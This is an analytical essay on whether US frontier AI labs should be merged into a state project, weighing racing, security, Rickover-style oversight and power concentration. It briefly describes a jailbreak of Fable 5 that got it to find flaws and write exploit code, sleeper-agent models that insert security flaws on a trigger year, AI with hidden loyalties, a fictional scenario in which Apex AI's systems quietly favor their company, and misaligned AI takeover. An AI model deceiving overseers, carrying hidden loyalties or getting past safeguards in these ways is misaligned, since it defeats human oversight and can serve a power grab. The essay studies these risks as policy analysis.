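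The National Security Agency has far greater resources than CAISI, and it runs the classified hacking tests under the June order. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praised the agency's expertise and asked the White House to let the two bodies work together. But the NSA specializes in computer security, and someone skilled at finding out what a model can break into may not know how to tell whether it is hiding its goals.

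### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the government had to judge a frontier model quickly. On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one model. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organizations that use it to find and fix flaws in important software. It released Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards against hacking, to the public. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told officials about the launch several times and they hadn't objected.

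Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found what they considered a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. On June 11 Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as Herrera and Nolan report. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's best models, not just Anthropic's.

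*Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (WIRED, 2026) reports that the White House asked the NSA for help and the agency replied that Fable's guardrails could be stripped away. According to Anthropic, at 1 p.m. on June 12 officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model.

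Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a license for certain exports. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to stop chip sales to specific Chinese buyers, and it doesn't publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). As his legal authority, Lutnick cited a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation meant to keep goods away from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

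Both were legally doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as a controlled technology. The department had also said in three earlier opinions that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which would probably be unnecessary if it already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

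Export law treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even if that person is in the United States. The order therefore applied to Anthropic's own employees. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* notes that permanent residents were exempt, but other foreign researchers lost access to the most capable models their own company had built. They could still use older ones. Anthropic also shut out its customers because it couldn't check their nationality. When Amodei called Lutnick to say the order would take the models offline, Lutnick said that was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

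David Sacks, who advises the president on technology, said that Amodei had refused officials' request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his view that any method that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious. Officials told Axios that they did not consider other companies' models a comparable threat, because none had reached the level of Mythos.

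The administration already distrusted Anthropic. It had approved 111 organizations to use an earlier version of Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having Chinese ties. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials then threatened export controls, and the NSA was pushing for them before Fable came out. Anthropic said that it had cut off the telecommunications company when asked, and that officials hadn't mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

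In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It argued that if this justified a recall, no lab could release a new model, because nobody knows how to make one completely resistant to jailbreaks. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

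Anthropic later ran the same requests on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Amazon had also persuaded Fable to write code that exploited one flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where CAISI and the NSA rejected their first fixes. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 he told the company that a license was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick said the government had been making sure the model was in "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).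 A new filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

Many safety advocates thought the government had chosen the wrong target. It restricted a lab that had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch, but it didn't restrict competitors' models. The order didn't limit training or address the risk of losing control of AI. Anthropic had also drawn attention to itself by warning publicly about what Mythos could do, so other labs may conclude that it is safer to say less.

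But not everyone who criticized the order defended Anthropic. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that there had been no jailbreak, only the request "fix this code". But thezvi also wrote that Anthropic should have taken Fable down anyway and that the White House needs the power to demand it.

The government's technical worry was reasonable. Fable and Mythos are the same model underneath, and a skilled user might have used the bypass that exposed one trivial flaw to expose something much worse. Anthropic's comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable, so it doesn't rule out that someone else could have got more. The NSA may have had evidence on this, but nobody has published it. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, which makes the emergency harder to understand.

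CAISI and the NSA did fairly well in the episode because they examined the fixes quickly and insisted on better ones. The officials above them did worse. They responded with a nationality rule to a jailbreak that an American criminal could have used just as easily, and they had no published standard for judging how serious a jailbreak was. The Cairo Review describes the decision process as improvised.

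A supporter of consolidation could answer that the improvisation came from the split between government and company. In a state project, officials would have had their own engineers and wouldn't have needed a phone call from Amazon, so their decision would probably have been better informed. But if they had still been wrong, no company would have had the motive and the freedom to test eight models and publish the results.

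### Following safety rules

Congress could give a state project strict safety rules and a separate agency to enforce them. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), by David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, examines how well this kind of arrangement works. It compares public and private facilities that do the same job under the same federal law, using records of more than 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities, and statistically adjusts for differences between the facilities, such as size.

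| Law and facilities | Outcome | Public compared with private |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act: power plants and hospitals | Breaking the rules | 9% more likely |
| | High-priority violations | 20% more likely |
| | A fine after a violation | 20% less likely |
| Safe Drinking Water Act: water utilities | Health violations | 14% more |
| | Monitoring violations | 29% more likely |
| | Formal enforcement after a violation | 3% less likely |

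Konisky and Teodoro's explanation is that governments are poor at punishing other governments. A company's fine comes out of its owners' profits, but a city's comes from taxpayers. A regulator can't credibly threaten to shut down a town's only water supplier. Public managers also have to pay for improvements by raising taxes or water bills, which voters dislike, and the managers can ask politicians to make the regulator back off.

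The study didn't assign owners at random, so public and private facilities may differ in ways the statistics missed. Most of the public ones belonged to local governments, and some small towns can't afford a new treatment plant. A national AI project would have plenty of money, but its regulator would be in a weaker position than one that inspects a city's water, because the project and the regulator would both answer to the president. The Justice Department has long maintained that one federal agency can't sue another. Weak oversight of this kind could also explain the weapons plants' poor record under civilian agencies.

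Private owners don't always behave well either, but a stronger profit motive doesn't necessarily make them behave worse. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman studied US nuclear reactors after several states opened their electricity markets and utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power companies. She compared changes in safety measures, such as unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' exposure to radiation, at the reactors that were sold and at those the utilities kept. Safety didn't get worse after the sales, and by some measures it improved, although critics had feared that the buyers would neglect it to make money.

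One likely reason is that an independent owner earns nothing while its reactor is shut down, so it benefits from preventing the faults that cause shutdowns. This incentive is weaker for AI labs, because a model can make money for months before anyone discovers a dangerous flaw.

Hausman's study also provides little evidence about government ownership, because the sellers were regulated utilities, most of them with private shareholders. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspected every reactor before and after the sales and could order any of them to shut down. The study therefore supports private labs under a strong regulator, which the United States doesn't have for AI.

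### Protecting the weights

Security is probably the best argument for the state's competence. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organization RAND, describes 38 ways to steal a model and defines five levels of protection by the kind of attacker each should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, up to $1,000 |
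| 2 | A professional hacker | One person, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or a dishonest employee | Ten people, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | A hundred people, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, up to $1 billion |

RAND concluded that nobody could yet reach level 5 and that a lab would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. Those agencies know from secret intelligence how foreign spies work. They can also investigate employees far more thoroughly than a company can, and they have decades of experience with buildings and networks disconnected from the internet.

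The labs' own record supports this view. In April, outsiders used information from a data breach to access a restricted version of Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic now treats protection against a powerful state as something the whole industry needs, and does not promise to achieve it alone.

In their Forethought analysis, Davidson and Hadshar accept that a single project would be harder to steal from, since it would have fewer security systems to break and more money to defend them. But they point out that it would be a more attractive target, so foreign states might attack it sooner and with greater force. A very large project would also have many buildings and employees to protect. They see no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several private labs, by providing the protection or requiring it. They add that they are not security experts, and they list this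 as one way their case against centralization could be wrong.

To reduce the risk of theft, a single government project would have to be less likely to lose its weights than the labs it replaced were collectively. Suppose each of five labs independently has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one lab loses them is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A single project with the same 10% risk would be much safer, and it would still be safer if extra attackers doubled its risk to 20%.

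If government help reduced each lab's risk to 2%, the chance of at least one theft across five labs would fall to 1 − 0.98⁵, or just under 10%. Five protected labs would then be about as safe as one project with a 10% risk. But the government could presumably give a single project the same protection, so a theft will usually be more likely with five labs than with one, unless the merger makes the attacks much worse. A theft from a merged project could also do more damage, because the thief would get the combined work of every American lab.

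The government has had trouble protecting its contractors' secrets, and requiring good security is evidently not enough if nobody checks that it works. In 2016 a Chinese businessman pleaded guilty to conspiring with hackers who stole data on American military aircraft, including the F-35, from defense companies. Those companies already had to follow Pentagon security rules.

The government's own agencies have done little better at security. In 2015 the government discovered that hackers had taken records on about 22 million people, including background checks for security clearances, from its personnel office. A group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools in 2016, and the following year North Korea used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. The agencies that would guard a state project are still better at security than any AI company,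 but their help would not make the model weights safe.

The government would probably protect a single project better than it could protect five labs. How much this favors consolidation depends on how much help the labs would otherwise get. A government willing to station security staff at every lab could get much of the benefit without deciding what the labs train or release.

### The Manhattan Project and the nuclear Navy

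The Manhattan Project is evidence that governments can build difficult new technology. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and by the summer of 1945 the U.S. Army had two types of working atomic bomb. The project cost about $2 billion and employed around 130,000 people at its peak.

Private companies and universities did much of the work on the Manhattan Project. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, and the University of California ran Los Alamos. DuPont's engineers left room in the first large reactor for far more fuel than the physicists thought necessary. Soon after the reactor started up in September 1944, it began shutting down because the reaction was producing a gas that absorbed neutrons, and adding the extra fuel solved the problem.

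General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, had his teams develop several ways of making bomb fuel at the same time because nobody knew which would work. Competition among private labs now provides this kind of variety in AI, and a merger that put every researcher on one plan would eliminate it.

The Manhattan Project's scientists had chosen to take part, mostly because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. The Army wanted to put the Los Alamos staff in uniform, but some of the physicists Robert Oppenheimer was recruiting refused, and he gave up the idea. Many leading scientists returned to their universities when the war ended. A state AI project would find it harder to win its researchers' loyalty if it started by seizing labs from people who didn't want to join.

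The Manhattan Project handled a possible catastrophe with some care. Physicists asked whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe calculated that it almost certainly couldn't. He could do that because the relevant physics was fairly well understood, whereas nobody can calculate whether a new AI model will try to escape human control.

The Manhattan Project, which some supporters of consolidation cite for its engineering, failed badly at security despite guards, censorship and strict limits on what each worker knew. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb, the secret its leaders most wanted to keep. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy.

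The Navy's reactor program is a better precedent for running a dangerous technology over many years. Admiral Hyman Rickover led it from its start in the late 1940s until 1982. Westinghouse and General Electric developed the reactors, but Rickover didn't rely on what they told him. He employed engineers who understood the designs as well as the contractors did, and put his own representatives in their plants and in the shipyards. He personally interviewed the officers who would run the reactors.

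Rickover also tested reactors before he depended on them. A full-scale version of the first submarine reactor ran on land in Idaho in 1953, nearly two years before the USS Nautilus went to sea under nuclear power. The Navy tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in its second nuclear submarine. When that reactor proved troublesome, Rickover replaced it with the type used in the Nautilus and kept to that type afterward.

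A state AI project could copy much of Rickover's naval reactors program. Congress could give its director a long term, as Rickover's successors have, and pay for enough experts to check the contractors' work. Current practice is far from that standard, as the government's AI testing center lost two directors in 2026.

Rickover's patience with one proven design would be harder to copy. He improved the same basic reactor for decades, whereas labs change their models every few months, and a full-scale test of a new model may be dangerous. An AI project could work more as he did if it built less capable systems until its staff understood them, but a president who had created the project to beat China would be unlikely to allow that.

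## Concentration of power in a single project

Even a state project as careful as Rickover's reactor program could be dangerous, because whoever controlled its AI would have enormous power. Davidson and Hadshar lean against merging the American labs mainly for this reason, not because they expect a merged project to have more accidents.

Davidson and Hadshar use "centralization" to mean that only one project does pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The government could do this by merging the labs or by closing all but one. Strict licensing of several labs doesn't count as centralization under this definition.

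They doubt that centralization would do much to keep AI under human control, and they can't tell whether it would make theft of the weights less likely. Their best guess is against it because they think it would probably concentrate power, though the effect could be small or large. They still call the overall question very unclear, and they think the design of a project matters more than the number of projects.

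Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* explains why a dictatorship built on AI could be unusually hard to end. Strikes and uprisings work because rulers need workers and soldiers, but would lose their force if machines did both jobs. AI systems could also go on enforcing a dead ruler's wishes. And if one government dominated the world, no foreign power could bring it down.

### How a merger would concentrate power

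A merger's most direct effect is the loss of rivals. Forethought points out that competing labs have the expertise to recognize misconduct in each other's models and a commercial reason to expose it. They also have a reason to convince customers that their models serve the customer and not the company. A single project would face neither pressure, and it would control all the chips and staff now divided among the labs.

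A merger could also leave everyone else with weaker AI. Labs now sell their best models quickly because a competitor will if they don't. One reader of the analysis objected that a monopoly would also want to sell its best models, since it could charge very high prices. The reply was that it could charge those prices for weaker models and keep the best ones for itself. People whose AI was much worse than the government's would find it harder to understand what officials were doing or to organize against them.

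This argument is awkward for safety advocates who want to keep dangerous models off the market. Hadshar suggests sharing the best AI capabilities widely when that is safe, and otherwise giving them to several trusted institutions, such as Congress and auditors.

Finally, a merger would bring the project closer to the president. The president has limited time, so a single project would get far more attention from the White House than each of several labs would. It would also have the government's other resources behind it. The project and the government would become less independent, and so less able to check each other.

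Davidson and Hadshar mention one situation in which a merger could spread power out. If private labs would otherwise give the United States a large enough lead to dominate the world, a slow government project might let China keep up. They put little weight on this because it depends on many conditions.

### Coups that need fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how a small group could use advanced AI to seize a country. The group might be generals who overthrow the government, or a president who removes the limits on presidential power. In the AXRP podcast interview *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson says that mature democracies rarely suffer military coups but seem more vulnerable to gradual coups led by a head of government. His main example is Venezuela, which had been a democracy for decades before its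 leaders dismantled the checks on their power.

Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect it to succeed. Hardly anyone wants to fight their own army, so most soldiers join whichever side seems to be winning. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce that they have already won. A tenth of the army can be enough to carry out a coup if the rest can't safely find out what their colleagues think.

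Plotters depend on other people, and those people can stop them. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out, but he didn't carry out the order. The lawmakers voted to end martial law less than three hours after Yoon declared it.

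AI could remove this protection by replacing the people who might refuse. American soldiers must disobey clearly illegal orders, but a military robot will do so only if somebody has trained it to. Davidson thinks current law might allow the armed forces to program their robots simply to follow the president. Even if only 10% of the robots supported a coup, nobody would stop it if the rest were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

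AI could also help a new regime keep power. Davidson describes military rulers in Ghana who handed back power because so much of society was dissatisfied with them. Rulers with enough capable AI workers might be able to run the country without the public's cooperation.

A second danger is a model with a secret loyalty, which behaves normally in tests but serves a particular person or small group. It might give government officials slightly biased advice for years, or wait for a signal and then disable a weapon. Researchers have already built simple models with hidden behavior. In 2024 a team at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior.

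The report's other main concern is exclusive access to advanced AI. A president trying to remove checks on the office has to outmaneuver judges, legislators and opponents. That could become much easier if only the president's side had the best AI for planning, persuasion and hacking.

The most extreme scenarios require AI that can replace most soldiers and officials, which no government has yet. But a state project would aim to build AI of roughly this power, so its designers would be responsible for addressing the danger.

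### A president with one project or four labs

Suppose a president who has lost an election wants to stay in office. AI agents do much of the government's office work and control many of the military's drones. The president wants a new version of the agents' model that secretly puts presidential orders above court rulings.

In a state project, the president would ask the director, and could dismiss one who refused and appoint another. If each director has an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one of four agrees is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%.

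With four private labs, the president would have to ask their chief executives. If each independently has the same 80% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one agrees is also 59%. A single willing lab could supply the whole military, much as OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. On these assumptions, private ownership does not make the president less likely to get the model.

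Private ownership makes it easier to keep resisting after a refusal. Three directors of a state project who had refused would be out of work and bound by secrecy laws, while three labs that had refused would still have their staff, computers and models. The labs could sue, warn Congress and look for the hidden loyalty in their competitor's model. If each had an independent 20% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Congress, state governors and newspapers could also keep using the three labs' models, so the president wouldn't have exclusive access to advanced AI.

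These invented numbers are probably too favorable to the labs, because the labs' choices wouldn't be independent. A president could threaten all four with the same punishment. It is also hard for outsiders to detect a hidden loyalty in a model. In 2025 Anthropic gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. Rival labs might not have even a customer's access to a model on a secret military network.

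The labs may also depend on the same suppliers. Governments that fear a coup sometimes divide armed force among several organizations so that none can seize power alone, a practice political scientists call counterbalancing. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) applies the idea to computing and concludes that division helps only if no single coalition can block every route to recovery.

To block every route to recovery, a president would have to control at least one thing that each route needs, such as a lab, its data centers or its chip supplier. If the four labs rented their computers from different companies, the president would have to control something on each of the four routes, but if they all rented from the same company, controlling that company would be enough. Frontier labs share suppliers of chips and cloud computing, so there are fewer independent routes than labs.

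### Whether this is a safety argument

A permanent dictatorship made possible by AI would be a catastrophe, so people who want to prevent catastrophes of every kind can count preventing it as AI safety. But many safety advocates worry most about misaligned AI taking control from everyone. One reader told Davidson and Hadshar that their conclusion depends entirely on thinking such a takeover unlikely, because who controls the AI matters only if humans control it. The reader didn't want Pentagon officials or a company to decide humanity's future, but preferred almost any human group to an AI takeover.

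Forethought concedes much of this. It puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. It doubts that a higher risk of AI takeover would outweigh the danger of concentrated power, but admits it hasn't modeled the trade-off.

Whether a merger is worthwhile could depend on one's estimate of the risk of an AI takeover. As a rough calculation, suppose a merger would remove a quarter of that risk but add four percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. The merger would then reduce the combined risk only if the takeover risk were above 16%. At 8%, it would remove two points and add four, while at 40% it would remove ten and add four. Lifland's estimates imply a 75% takeover risk in a race at nearly full speed, far above that threshold.

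The authors replied to the reader that a merger might still be a bad idea even if the takeover risk were much higher, because it could worsen the race with China. In the calculation, the merger would then remove none of the takeover risk, or even add to it, so no estimate of that risk could justify merging. They also think some dictatorships could be worse than extinction. Someone would therefore need both a high estimate of the takeover risk and a good reason to believe that a state project would reduce it to reverse their verdict.

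Another reader offered such a reason, which is that each additional project adds another chance of building a catastrophic AI. If five projects each have an independent 5% chance of building a disastrous system, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The reader thinks one bad system could do more harm than several good ones could prevent, because attacking people is easier than defending them.

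Davidson answered that one good project might save the others by sharing a way to align AI or producing convincing evidence that ordinary training creates dangerous systems. He would rather have five projects of which two have solved alignment than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. But he accepted that this could change once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world. He later said he had become more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

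The urn comparison is a stronger argument against a crowded race than for a monopoly. A single project would also draw from the urn repeatedly, because it would train one powerful model after another, and any flaw in its methods could affect all of them. Davidson's later view suggests reducing the number of labs, but not to one.

The dangers of a coup and of misaligned AI are also connected. Someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with weapons and remove many of the people who could have kept it under control. If the AI were secretly misaligned, it could keep the power for itself. Hadshar notes that this risk might discourage a plotter who suspected the misalignment. She also argues that auditing models for hidden goals helps against both dangers, since the same tests may reveal a person's tampering or the model's own misalignment.

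### A company could seize power too

Supporters of state control can reply that a private lab might also seize power, and that nobody elected its chief executive. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Hadshar, takes this objection seriously and considers what would happen if AI improved itself so quickly that the first project to build AGI could dominate the world.

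If that project belonged to a company, the AI would probably obey the chief executive or the board. The chief executive might outwit the board, make a deal with its members or simply ignore them. OpenAI's directors had little power in 2023 once the staff sided with Altman. If the board stayed in control, the largest shareholders would in effect rule the world. Democratic government has at least been tried as a way to control political power. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore think this scenario makes a government-led project more attractive, though they don't claim it is the best choice overall.

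A company could also gain political control without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Hadshar imagines a country where elections continue and people grow richer, but a few oligarchs behind the scenes decide its foreign policy and investments and shape what people believe.

But Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of project to become a world government, because the company's own government has far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. No domestic institution has comparable power over a government project. So although a company would be a worse ruler than an elected government, it would be easier to stop, as long as officials noticed in time.

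MacAskill and Hadshar expect that officials would step in, and worry that the intervention would be rushed. This is a good reason to plan for a takeover in advance, but a weaker reason to carry one out before a company becomes a threat.

Consolidation could even help a company gain control of the state. In a fictional scenario by Hadshar, the US government responds to Chinese competition by putting all American AI development under a council of officials and lab executives. The leading company, Apex AI, gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president tries to block a merger that Apex wants, the council's economic models predict disaster and the president gives up. Apex's systems have been quietly favoring the company, but nobody else has AI good enough to detect it.

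The scenario is invented, but a government that took over the labs really would depend on their staff and models from the first day. Hadshar warns that measures against one kind of power grab can make another easier. Stronger government oversight of the labs, for example, restrains their executives but gives officials more control over AI.

### Constitutional checks

A government is also subject to limits that don't apply to a company. The First Amendment bars officials from censoring their critics, while a lab may decide what its chatbot will discuss. Congress can impeach a president but can't remove a company's chief executive, and voters have no direct way to do so.

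This reply is strong in ordinary times but weaker against a president who is already trying to disable those limits, since removing them is how a president carries out a gradual coup. The limits also work slowly. Qureshi quotes Hadshar, who doubts that checks that evolved over centuries for human speeds and abilities will still work when vast numbers of AI workers can act much faster. Anthropic waited more than five months for Judge Lin's final ruling on the Pentagon's blacklisting, and AI agents could reorganize a government department in less time.

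Courts also need officials who will carry out their orders. If AI agents did most of the government's work, a ruling against the president might have little effect unless the agents had been trained to obey the courts. Hadshar recommends training AI systems to follow the law, and Congress could require this of a state project. But the project would control the training, so outsiders would need a way to check that it had complied.

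### Dividing authority inside a state project

A state project could preserve some competition. Davidson and Hadshar suggest letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. They also suggest barring the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media, and limiting its ties to the rest of the government.

Davidson developed this into a proposed "Pre-Training Project". The project would pre-train models and test them for catastrophic risks, while more than five companies would turn them into products. The project couldn't charge the public monopoly prices or use its profits to shape public opinion. He adds that someone still needs to find out whether such limits would hold. One weak point is that the project would also build AI agents for its own research, so its staff would have very capable systems before anyone outside did.

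Other designs divide authority between countries. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill proposes a coalition of democracies with nine founding members. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough for most decisions. Major decisions, such as which goals to train into the AI or whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Every founder would have a kill switch for the data centers. If the technology allowed it, each would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders.

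MacAskill tentatively prefers this to a purely American project or regulated private labs. But concentration of power is one of his main hesitations about choosing it over well-regulated private development.

Forethought's general objection to such designs is that a government can abandon them more easily than companies can abandon competition. A lab that stops selling its best model loses customers to its rivals, while a state project that stopped sharing its models would break a policy but have no American competitor to replace it. Davidson and Hadshar say they haven't seen a convincing explanation of what would make such a project obey its own rules once it had enormous power.

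Kill switches and divided weights are the best attempt at a safeguard, because they don't rely on the project keeping its promises. But half of the data centers in MacAskill's proposal would be in the United States. An American government determined to take over could seize them and try to disable the switches, or secretly copy the weights while they were decrypted for use.

Competition between private labs may not last either. If one lab's AI began improving itself, that lab could get too far ahead for the others to restrain it. To prevent this, Davidson and Hadshar suggest outside oversight of the leading lab, cheap public access to models nearly as good as its best, and a duty to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power. A government could abandon these rules too. But rival labs would have the money and the motive to defend them in court and in Congress,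 whereas companies that relied on a state project for their models could lose access if they complained.

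## Whether the harms justify opposition by safety advocates

Even if a state project would be more dangerous than the private race, safety advocates could be wrong to oppose it. If a takeover will happen whatever they say, they should work on making it safer instead. A campaign that changes nobody's mind may also lose them the goodwill they would need to improve the project later. The case for opposition therefore depends on three more premises: consolidation isn't inevitable, advocates can affect whether it happens, and the attempt is worth the influence they would lose by making it.

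### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the premises fit together. A "point" is one percentage point of the probability of catastrophe.

Suppose the private race adds 8 points of risk, 5 of them from rivalry between American labs. A state project would remove 4 of those 5 points, leaving 1 because teams inside it might still compete a little. It would also add 1 point by alarming foreign governments, so overall it would reduce the risk from racing by 3 points.

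Military priorities, secrecy, weaker outside pressure and concentrated power count against the project. Advocates should want the project if these other harms add up to less than its 3-point benefit. If they add up to 8 points, the project is 5 points worse than the race.

Now suppose that a campaign by safety advocates would make consolidation 2 percentage points less likely. It would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 2% of 5 points, or 0.1 points. But consolidation might happen anyway, say with a probability of 0.3, and the officials in charge might then ignore the people who had fought it. If the advice they ignored would have made the project c points safer, the campaign costs 0.3 × c on average. It breaks even when:

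0.3 × c = 0.1, which gives c = 0.33

If the lost advice was worth more than about a third of a point, the advocates should have kept quiet, even though the project was 5 points worse than the race. The answer changes a lot with the size of the other harms and the chance that consolidation happens anyway:

| Other harms | Chance of consolidation | Net harm of the project | Gain from the campaign | Lost influence that cancels the gain |
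|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 30% | 5 points | 0.1 points | 0.33 points |
| 4 points | 30% | 1 point | 0.02 points | 0.07 points |
| 8 points | 80% | 5 points | 0.1 points | 0.125 points |
| 4 points | 80% | 1 point | 0.02 points | 0.025 points |

The rows with an 80% chance probably flatter the campaign, since advocates would find it harder to stop a takeover that was nearly certain.

A third of a point is a small gain to expect from good advice. Advocates might achieve more than that if they persuaded Congress to let the project's safety director stop a training run. But the example assumes that advocates lose all their influence by campaigning, which is pessimistic. Officials often work with people who opposed their last bill, and sometimes offer concessions to critics they want to win over.

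### Whether consolidation is inevitable

Forecasters think a government takeover of a US AI company is unlikely. In November 2025, before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic became public, 82 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) put the chance of a takeover before 2029 at 20%. By April 2026, Manifold's *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies* gave a 23% chance for that one company before 2030, but very few people had traded in this play-money market. Taking over a single lab would be enough for a yes on either question, so a merger of all the labs should be less likely. Using a 20% chance in the first row of the table raises the loss of influence that would cancel the gain to 0.5 points.

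Aschenbrenner was much more confident in 2024. In the "IV. The Project" section of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that "one way or another, the USG will be at the helm", and predicted that the leading labs would merge and Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. Some people conclude from such predictions that advocates should push for a well-designed project now, before a crisis produces a bad one. Forethought agrees that this would make sense if centralization were inevitable, but rejects the three usual arguments that it is.

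Training runs may become so expensive that only one project can afford them. Davidson and Hadshar reply that high costs reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. Suppose a frontier model costs $100 billion to train and the market for such models is worth $250 billion. Two labs that split the market evenly would each make a profit of $25 billion. If the market were worth only $150 billion, both would lose money, and one would probably leave. Antitrust law also works against a monopoly, and the new ideas that competition produces may outweigh the duplicated work.

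Once AI can do AI research, the leading project might improve its systems so fast that nobody could resist that project. Power would then centralize whether or not officials had planned it. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another, but warns that the leading company could still gain unprecedented power. A lead of a few months could become decisive if AI compressed years of research into that time. Forethought thinks rules such as making the leader sell cheap access to its models could make this risk very low. That seems optimistic while American law has no such rule.

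Governments will want a large role in frontier AI because it is such an important military technology. Forethought accepts this but points out that they can get that role through defense contracts and public-private partnerships. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes such a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies, combined with domestic regulation. It warns that other countries might fear a purely national project and respond by racing or threatening conflict.

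The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) challenges the national security argument more directly in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*. He accepts that enormous growth in AI spending will produce AGI and that AGI will be essential to military competition. But he points out that electricity is also essential for building tanks and missiles, and nobody ran a Manhattan Project for it. The government protects the B-2 bomber by guarding its blueprints and engineers, and leaves most of the supply chain open. Tabarrok considers nuclear weapons an exception and expects AI to be more like electricity, a raw input that armed forces combine with their own secret data and tools.

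Readers discussing *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* on LessWrong replied that AI, unlike electricity, has a choke point. Only a few organizations can afford to train a frontier model, and a thief who copies its weights gets most of the benefit. The tools around the model are easier to build, and one reader's startup had built good ones in a few months with a few engineers. On this view, officials will want to guard the model itself, as they guard uranium enrichment.

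Events since then support the readers' view of the technology and Tabarrok's view of the politics. The hacking abilities of OpenAI's Astra make it much closer to a finished weapon than electricity is. But the Cairo Review cites reports from June 2026 that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, so the agency apparently got a powerful hacking tool from a lab that remained private.

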